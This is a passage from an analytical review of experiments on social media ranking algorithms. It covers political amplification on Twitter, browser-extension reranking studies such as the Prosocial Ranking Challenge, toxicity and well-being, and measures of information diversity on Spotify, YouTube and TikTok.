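A tilt to the right is older than Musk's ownership. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this control group to measure how far ranking spread politicians' posts between April and August 2020. Several of the researchers worked for the company. They defined amplification as

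amplification = (share of the ranked group that saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group that saw them) − 1

An amplification of 100 per cent therefore means twice the reach. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada the figures were 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in Britain 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that algorithms favour extremes.

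The advantage disappeared when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 10 of every 100 users chronologically and 20 with ranking, an amplification of 100 per cent. If they share all their readers in the chronological feed but none in the ranked one, the party's reach grows from 10 users to 40, an amplification of 300 per cent. If they share no readers in the chronological feed but all of them in the ranked one, the party's reach stays at 20 and its amplification is zero. The party figures are therefore not evidence that ranking favours a typical right-wing politician over a typical left-wing one.

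By 2020 some members of the control group had gone four years without personalised ranking. Gauthier and colleagues would have needed a group much like this to test the effects of first or prolonged exposure to ranking. But Huszár and colleagues measured only reach, so they could not tell whether the users with ranking had come to hold different opinions.

### Other people's feeds

The algorithm influenced even that control group, because its members saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues therefore thought their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. They also noted that Twitter had used the same comparisons to improve its ranking, which changed the treatment during the experiment.

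Experiments on a few thousand people also leave out any change in what creators post. Participants argue with friends whose feeds stay the same, which may pull the participants' opinions back, and participants may influence people the researchers don't survey. The total effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one, and a bigger sample would not show which.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated giving every user a chronological feed. In the simulation, users each made 1.5 fewer reposts on average and spread them more evenly across the accounts they already reposted. Engagement rose in about a third of the months, so the direction of the effect depended on when the change happened. The simulation concerned reposts, so conclusions about opinions would require further assumptions.

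### When a change of opinion is a loss

A shift towards conservative positions does not in itself make users worse off. Someone who reads more about inflation and decides it matters more than she had thought may be glad to have changed her mind. Critics who consider the shift harmful because of its direction should ask whether an equal shift to the left would worry them as much.

Gauthier and colleagues found that people used X more with the algorithm on but were no more satisfied with their lives, and their figures make a drop in satisfaction of more than about 0.1 SD unlikely. These results are consistent with the extra use bringing no benefit, but also with it bringing a small pleasure that a question about life as a whole could not detect.

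A stronger objection concerns political power. Around 54 million American adults use X, according to Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. If a company can change the opinions of even some of them by changing a default, people may reasonably object whichever way the opinions move, because everyone has to live under the government those users help elect.

Seeing less news is a clearer loss to users than a change of opinion, at least for those who use a platform to stay informed. On Facebook, removing reshares reduced news knowledge by 0.07 SD, a larger effect than any of the three experiments had on affective polarization. X's ranking removes more than half of the posts from news organisations, but Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about their opinions and did not test their news knowledge.

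## Experiments that change the ranking rule

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in several ways, so the null results from testing one on Facebook don't show whether a narrower change would affect people. Several teams, working without the platforms' help, have since changed only one feature of each platform's existing feed, such as how high hostile posts appear.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

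When someone opens a social media site on a computer, the browser requests a batch of posts from the platform's server and displays them. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can change the batch before the browser displays it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built one for Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. It fetches the first few dozen posts and sends their text to the researchers' server, where language models score each one. The server can move, remove or add posts, and the browser displays the new list instead of the platform's. Advertisements and posts without text keep their places.

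Scoring takes time, and a slow feed might change how much people use a site. The server therefore always waits half a second before it replies. The control group's posts also go to the server and come back unchanged.

Extensions of this kind don't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Researchers also cannot search all of the platform's posts. They can only rearrange the posts the platform has picked and add others they have collected themselves.

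The platform's own algorithm keeps running during these experiments. In one that hid toxic posts for six weeks, the platforms kept offering equally toxic posts to both groups, with an average toxicity score of 0.064 for the treated group and 0.063 for the control group. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the groups to the hiding of posts. However, a platform that changed its own rule would also retrain its models on how people responded to the new feed.

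### Hostile posts moved up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A language model identified political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw at the start.

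Participants used their usual feed for three days, and then the researchers changed some participants' feeds for a week. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 took part in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The other 529 took part in one that added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

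| Change compared with the control group | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| The same, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the effects on feelings in the table are statistically significant but imprecise. For example, the plausible range for the first change in warmth is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

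The in-feed questions appeared just after the place where a hostile post was, or would have been, so they measured immediate reactions. The survey after the experiment detected no difference in anger or sadness, which suggests that these emotions passed quickly.

The two experiments changed warmth by about the same amount, although by a rough calculation the first removed about 15 hostile posts a day from the average participant's feed and the second added only about four. Nyhan and colleagues had warned that adding like-minded content might raise polarization more than removing it would lower it, and these figures are consistent with that. But the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it, and the added posts may have differed from those the algorithm would have picked.

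Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. Their data only weakly support this conclusion. When they pushed hostile posts down, participants reposted 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent. The rates were therefore 38 and 16 per cent lower than in the control group. In the other experiment, both rates were higher than in the control group. Chance could explain all four differences, but each is in the direction expected if hostile posts increased engagement. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a change of about two degrees in warmth, not a change in reposts.

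### Six weeks without toxic posts

The toxicity experiment found clearer effects on use. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements. After a two-week baseline, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half the participants.

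A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, predicting the share of human raters who would call it toxic. For the raters, a toxic comment was a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, and posts lower on the page moved up to fill the gap. It hid 6.6 per cent of all content, which cut average toxicity by 73 per cent.

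Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7 per cent. Time on Twitter did not change significantly. Participants saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements on Facebook and about 6 per cent fewer on Twitter, though the Twitter drop was only marginally significant. The extension could not have caused these drops directly by hiding advertisements, because the researchers counted hidden ones too.

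People also opened 24 per cent fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13 per cent fewer on Twitter. There was no strong evidence of a change in likes and posts, which other people can see. This may be because some people want to read arguments without appearing to endorse them.

Meanwhile, participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. This was about as much time as they gave up on Facebook and YouTube combined. A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to rivals that leave them up.

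Participants' own posts became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter, though the extension never hid anything they had written. This suggests that reading toxic posts leads people to write more toxic posts themselves.

A fall in use does not show that the feed got worse for its readers. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to 4,120 people and let them click to read the comments, for no extra pay. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click. The researchers then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts later. They found some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it was unpleasant. The amount did not differ significantly for a post that only contained swearing, and people rated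 that post as more entertaining than a cleaner version.

Hateful posts may thus attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen them. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), by three members of the team, presents a model in which a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if it makes people stay longer. In the model, harmful content reduces what people will pay for a subscription, so a platform that charges one has no such incentive unless people join because others are there.

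### Five rules on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger than either of these experiments. It tested rules that promote good content, including one that also demotes bad content. Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 American users to one of five ranking rules or a control group. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The organisers chose two of the rules, and outside teams won a competition to supply the other three.

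Several of the rules are forms of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. An engagement formula, by contrast, can give a high score to a post that delights one side and enrages the other. X already uses bridging in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

*Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by their average score for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The scores come from classifiers made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund this part of the experiment. The rule moves posts by about 15 places in a list of 50. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance after discovering that it mostly measured comment length.

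*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for bad qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here includes moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. A moving personal story that ends with an insult to the other party might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity (invented figures). Its total is zero, so it ranks below a bland post that scores 0.1 for bridging and zero for the other two. Under *Uprank Bridging*, the story would rank above the bland post.

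*Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with others that both Republicans and Democrats should like. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Both ratings must be at least 3, so a post rated 3 and 3 qualifies but one rated 5 and 2 does not. No Republicans or Democrats rate the posts themselves, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings.

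*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party. The examples in the model's instructions include the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California and a well-known liberal who is sceptical about immigration. Some of the posts are also chosen so that the user will probably agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse.

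*Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news organisations into the user's feed without removing any. The added posts cover subjects like those already in the feed and make up at most 15 per cent of the day's posts. Half come from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

The table gives the effects on affective polarization and on reported experience in standard deviations, and those on use in minutes a day.

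| Rule | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
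| All five, as published | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

Polarization fell significantly under two of the rules and under all five together. The experience index measures whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The index fell significantly under *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's announcement, suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and mentions that nobody had tested the rules on users beforehand.

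News knowledge showed no detectable change, even among people who received extra news. Each survey tested it with only five headlines, so the estimate is rough. Its plausible range, from about −0.11 to +0.07 SD, includes a loss as large as the one from removing reshares on Facebook.

### Less toxicity and more loneliness

Well-being did not change either, and here the estimate is precise enough to make an effect larger than about 0.04 SD unlikely in either direction. By contrast, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found an effect using a similar extension in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, which followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and raised loneliness by 0.34 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal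 share of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was not just that people saw fewer posts.

The researchers think the toxic posts had kept people in touch with others. Someone who reads a friend's furious post about the council still gets news of the friend. Hiding the posts did more harm to people who saw more posts from peers, and almost none to heavy users of Reddit, where people mostly read posts by strangers. Most of the hidden political posts that took a recognisable side took the user's own. This fits the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which people minded hostility mainly when they were its target.

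This surprising result comes from one fairly small sample and needs repeating. The 2022 toxicity experiment found no effect on well-being, though only about half of its participants answered the final survey. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the rule that moved toxic posts down barely changed well-being. However, that survey asked how often people felt cheerful, calm or rested, not about clinical symptoms. Users may also still find a friend's post after it has been moved down the feed.

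### How firm is the fall in polarization?

The fall in polarization, 0.027 SD, is very small, and the evidence for it is moderate. If there were no real effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance in about one in forty experiments. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. Under the simplest and strictest correction for ten tests, the fall in polarization would no longer be significant, but the decline in reported experience still would be.

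The abstract also reports that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. The average gap was about 40 points, and the change is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Stray and colleagues compare it with the 2.1-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, about half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which someone who wants political opponents to like each other more may not count as progress. Neither this cooling nor the warming towards the other party is significant separately.

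Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. The groups lost similar shares of people, so the dropout probably did not cause the effect. But the result comes from people who were willing to keep the extension in their browser for months, and 62 per cent of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

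This result may not differ from the null findings from Facebook in 2020, although the team contrasts the two in its announcement and suggests that better rules made the difference. Cunningham estimates that the Facebook experiments could rule out only effects larger than roughly 0.03 SD, so they could have missed an effect of 0.027 SD. The evidence that some rules reduce polarization more than a chronological feed does comes more from Piccardi and colleagues' larger estimates, which are also imprecise.

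### Does a better feed cost engagement?

A chart could plot every possible ranking rule by how much engagement it produces and how much good it does for society. Some rules do worse on both counts than another rule. The remaining rules form the trade-off frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier. A platform inside the frontier could have more of both, but a platform on it can do more good only by giving up engagement.

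Facebook use fell when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, and it also fell under four of the five rules in the Challenge. One would expect this, because platforms already tune their feeds for engagement, so any outside change should reduce use. On X, however, people spent more time under four of the rules. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform is on the frontier, where improving another outcome means losing engagement. The best example is *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which reduced polarization and raised time on X by about 16 per cent.

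The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it for X. The extension changed a person's feeds on all three platforms at once, so it is unclear whether the new feed on X or the one on Facebook reduced polarization. People may also have spent more time on X because they were enjoying Facebook less. Hiding toxic posts in 2022 had shifted time to other sites, and time on X fell by half a minute under *Diverse Approval*, the only rule that did not reduce time on Facebook and Reddit. An experiment that changed only the feed on X would separate these explanations.

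The published averages for time spent, presented as covering all five rules, seem to describe only the two that just reorder posts. The supplement reports those two rules in a separate row, and its figures for time match the five-rule averages to within 0.001 of a minute. This may be because the method compares people who are equally far into the experiment on the same calendar date. The control group's count began in September with the first two rules, but the other three started in October and would mostly have had no match. A simple average of the five rules gives a gain of 0.13 minutes on X, rather than the published 0.32, and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

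The estimates in minutes may also be less certain than their significance levels suggest. Stray and colleagues calculated the margins of error with a method that relies on many days of data. The overall engagement result in the 2022 toxicity experiment was significant at the 1 per cent level with the same method, but only at the 10 per cent level with one that treats each person as a single unit.

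The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits X better than the other platforms. By the published averages, desktop time rose by about 11 per cent on X but fell by 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in the pre-registered plan *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, defined the main measure of time as the total across all three platforms. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2 per cent, and the fall was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It would be fairer to say that the experiment as a whole reduced polarization with little loss of engagement.

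How much engagement a platform loses probably depends on the method. Hiding toxic posts reduced desktop time on Facebook by 9 per cent and the number of advertisements seen by more than a quarter, while the Challenge's gentler reordering led to smaller losses. The announcement's claim that lower polarization doesn't *necessarily* reduce engagement is therefore compatible with the warning from the toxicity experiment that platforms face a trade-off.

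An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, avoids some of the problems of browser extensions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

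The engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more. These results suggest that a feed can demote toxic posts without becoming less enjoyable. But the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and users might enjoy a large company's version more because it would draw on far more data.

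### If a whole platform changed its rule

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of their rules. A platform's change would also apply to phones, which the extension did not cover. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, covering phones could at most roughly triple it, to about 0.09 SD. The increase would be much smaller for people who already did most of their scrolling on a computer.

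Their second argument is that less polarized people share less polarizing material, which would improve their friends' feeds too. The drop in toxic posting in the 2022 experiment supports this, but the Bluesky experiment does not. Its engagement feed showed people much more outrage without significantly changing what they posted, liked or shared.

The third argument is that creators, including journalists and politicians, might write more constructive posts if such posts reached more people. None of these experiments could measure that. Creators might also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive, much as X's users learned to write posts that attract replies. The nuance classifier that rewarded long comments would have been easy to exploit.

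Other effects would work in the opposite direction. If people who miss the arguments spend their time on a rival platform instead, as happened to some extent in 2022, the platform will improve its own feed without changing much of what they read. The announcement also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and "potentially compounding". The last survey took place three to four months after the rules took effect, while they were still running, so it provides no evidence about what happens after years of use or after a rule ends. The comparison with Piccardi and colleagues shows no sign of compounding, since their participants changed by a similar amount in one week, although they used X more heavily and saw more politics there.

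Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. It will show whether people keep using such a feed without being paid. But because users will choose the feed themselves, it will not show how much a platform-wide change would reduce polarization.

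## Information diversity in consumption records and simulated accounts

A civil feed can still show someone the same few subjects every day. Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* helped make this a common worry about personalisation. Researchers measure diversity in several ways, and a change to a recommender can raise it by one measure and lower it by another.

### Four measures on one example

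Suppose four people each watch ten videos on a platform with four channels. At first the platform recommends the same popular videos to everyone, and they all watch the same mixture. Then it personalises its recommendations, and each person settles on a favourite channel.

| Viewer | Sport | Cooking | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news | Entropy | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
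| Asha, after | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Ben, after | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Clara, after | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Dan, after | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 | +1 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly one person's viewing is spread. If s is the share of viewing that goes to a channel,

entropy = −(sum over all channels of s × ln s)

Entropy is zero for someone who watches a single channel and 1.39 for someone who watches all four equally. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally watched channels, which is easier to picture. For Asha, this number falls from 3.8 to 1.9.

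*Overlap* measures how much two people's diets have in common. One way to calculate it is to add up the smaller of the two people's shares for each channel. Asha and Clara have 20 per cent in common from sport and 10 per cent from left-leaning news, so their overlap is 30 per cent. The average over all six pairs of viewers falls from 100 per cent to 17 per cent.

The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally the audience is divided between sources:

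Gini = average difference between two channels' audiences ÷ (2 × average audience)

The average difference covers every pair of channels, including each channel with itself. The Gini is 0 if all channels have equal audiences and approaches 1 if one of many channels has the whole audience. Before personalisation, sport has 16 views and the other channels have 8 each, which gives a Gini of 0.15. Afterwards every channel has 10 views, so the Gini is 0.

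*Ideological slant* is the average political leaning of what someone watches. Here, left-leaning news scores −1, right-leaning news scores +1, and everything else is left out.

Personalisation has narrowed what each viewer watches while spreading the audience more evenly across channels. The average slant of the four viewers is still zero, although Clara and Dan are now at opposite ends of the scale. Asha and Ben watch half as much news as before, but their slant doesn't reflect this.

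The opposite can also happen, with individual diets that become more varied but all look the same.

### Podcasts chosen for each listener

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues tested which of these happens on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For about half of them, a model chose the podcasts, based mainly on the music each user listened to. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

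Personalisation increased podcasts streamed per user by 28.9 per cent. As in the example, it also made each user's listening narrower and users less alike. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. Differences between listeners, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, grew by 6 per cent.

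Personalisation also changed who listened to podcasts, which complicates the comparison of entropy. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either system, and found almost the same fall. But when they included everybody and gave non-listeners an entropy of zero, average entropy rose by 21 per cent because more people had started listening. Someone who starts listening to a single gardening podcast hears a narrow range of podcasts, but arguably a wider range of audio overall than when she only played music.

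The narrowing was also modest. An earlier version of the paper, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), put the fall in entropy at 0.07, equivalent to about 7 per cent fewer categories. People who listened only because of the personalised recommendations streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, and the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed one. Category labels are a rough guide to variety. A single family comedy with four labels has an entropy of 1.39, higher than that of any viewer in the table.

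Personalising podcasts also slightly narrowed what people played from other parts of the app, but all the effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the two-week experiment ended, so people's tastes had evidently not changed for long.

### Shopping without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes a trial involving 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which the company stopped using personal data to choose home-page recommendations. The recommendations became significantly more concentrated. According to Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024), mainstream products and larger sellers got more exposure, and purchases fell by 81 per cent.

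This fits the Spotify result and the Netflix researchers' explanation that a recommender defaults to hits when it has little data. Personal data therefore help niche sellers as well as customers with unusual tastes. But concentration is measured across the whole market, so any one customer's recommendations may still have become more varied when the system stopped guessing what that customer liked.

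The 81 per cent figure probably overstates the loss from a permanent ban. The change affected only home-page recommendations, so customers could still use search, and a company that had to work without personal data would presumably build a better system for doing so.

### News from the other side on Facebook

Most people who worry about filter bubbles are worried about politics, not podcast categories or product sales. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. He invited a random third to follow as many as four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another third to follow as many as four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half of those invited followed at least one. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of the outlets' posts to show them.

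People visited the websites of the outlets they had been offered, even when the outlets did not match their own politics. Over the first two weeks, the gap in slant between the news sites the two invited groups visited was 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. That is a large effect for an invitation that took a few clicks to accept, and much of what people read evidently depends on what they happen to be shown.

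The effect on attitudes was much smaller. Offering people outlets from the other side reduced affective polarization by 0.03 SD compared with offering like-minded ones, or by 0.06 SD among people who accepted. Opinions on political issues did not change detectably. Fewer than half of the participants answered the final survey, but dropout was similar in the two groups that Levy compared. The 2020 Facebook experiments could have missed an effect of 0.03 SD, so their null results don't contradict this finding.

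Levy also worked out why people saw fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, using the identity

posts seen from an outlet = whether the user follows it × its share of the posts in the feed × total posts seen

People were less willing to follow opposing outlets, and weaker evidence suggests that they used Facebook less after being offered such outlets. But the algorithm made the largest contribution, by showing people fewer posts from the opposing outlets among those they had agreed to follow.

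Levy's experiment is probably the best evidence that a political filter bubble exists on a real platform, but the algorithm seemed to make little difference to users in the control group, whose feeds contained news no more like-minded than the pages they had chosen to follow. Levy's explanation is that people who follow an opposing outlet unprompted are usually interested in it, so the algorithm is less likely to hide its posts. If so, ending Facebook's filtering of opposing outlets would have little effect on people who never follow any.

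### Separating the viewer's choices from YouTube's

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She was describing what researchers call a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. In a filter bubble, recommendations match the viewer's existing views but don't have to become more extreme.

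Early tests of such claims often ignored personalisation. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most studies started from chosen videos and followed the recommendations, without a real user's history. Audits have also disagreed about which way YouTube leans. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* found a lean to the left using 360 simulated accounts, while other researchers who used real people's accounts found a lean to the centre-right.

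Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, pointed out that slanted recommendations do not show that the recommender causes slanted viewing. If a user chooses right-leaning news 80 per cent of the time and YouTube recommends it 60 per cent of the time, an audit of the recommendations will find a strong slant, even though following them would make the user's viewing more balanced.

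They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, from a panel recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each person, four simulated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others followed recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar. The researchers defined

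user's preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following account watched

The difference was positive for all the rules and largest for the most partisan viewers. An account that only followed recommendations drifted towards the centre, while the real person did not. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the home page, especially after a longer history.

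This is strong evidence against an automatic rabbit hole on YouTube in those years. It is weaker evidence about where viewers' preferences came from, because "preference" in the formula includes any taste they acquired from earlier recommendations. YouTube also substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so Tufekci's description may have been accurate when she wrote it.

### Half a video of difference

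Slanted recommendations matter politically only if they change people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Balanced lists had two videos that agreed with the previous one and two that disagreed, while slanted lists had three that agreed and one that disagreed.

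Participants shown slanted lists watched more one-sided videos, but their opinions barely changed. Two of the few exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0-to-1 policy scale, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04.

However, the slanted lists did not change viewing much. They raised the like-minded share of chosen videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which is about a quarter to a half of one video out of the four each person chose. A null result from so small a difference is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a feed that someone has used for years.

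In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Over a single session, increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their views. Moderates' views did shift slightly depending on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative sequence, which shows that the experiment could detect persuasion.

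None of the recommendations drew on participants' viewing histories, so the experiments tested the effects of slant rather than personalisation. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects on a small, highly susceptible group.

### Teaching YouTube to recommend news

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, focused more on what they call interest bias, recommenders' tendency to suggest little besides entertainment. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For one group, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for two weeks, so that YouTube's algorithm would register an interest in news. Another group saw banners about the benefits of following the news,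 and a control group saw no change.

| Group that had news played in the background | News as share of recommendations | News as share of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Week before | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Two weeks of background news | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week after | 19.0% | 8.7% |

The banners had no significant effect. The background videos also moved the average slant of recommended political videos towards the centre, particularly for conservatives, and time spent on YouTube did not fall.

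The final week's figures are a more reliable measure of what recommendations do, because nothing was playing in the background by then. People still watched about twice as much news as at the start, so their earlier viewing did not simply reflect their tastes. But in both the first and last weeks, news made up about half as much of their viewing as of their recommendations, so YouTube was already offering these users more news than they wanted to watch.

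### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok's recommender chooses nearly everything viewers see, so they have fewer chances to correct it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long tests with simulated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from one party's supporters and then watched whatever TikTok recommended.

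Republican and Democratic accounts both received mostly like-minded political videos. Republican accounts got about 11.5 per cent more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more from the other side. Videos attacking the account's own party explain most of the second difference. Their rate was 14.2 per cent in recommendations to Democratic accounts and 5.8 per cent in recommendations to Republican accounts.

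Publicly visible likes, comments and views did not explain the imbalance. Ibrahim and colleagues could not determine the cause, but the accounts' training may have contributed. Eight of the twelve Democratic sources belonged to elected officials, whereas the Republican sources were more often independent creators, whose fans may have different tastes. The team could also classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations. Every account was new, so the results may not describe the feed of someone who has used TikTok for years.

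The Democratic accounts had more diverse feeds by a simple measure of slant. The extra diversity was mainly attacks on the viewer's own party, so it seems odd to count it in TikTok's favour.

### Rarer than feared, or badly measured?

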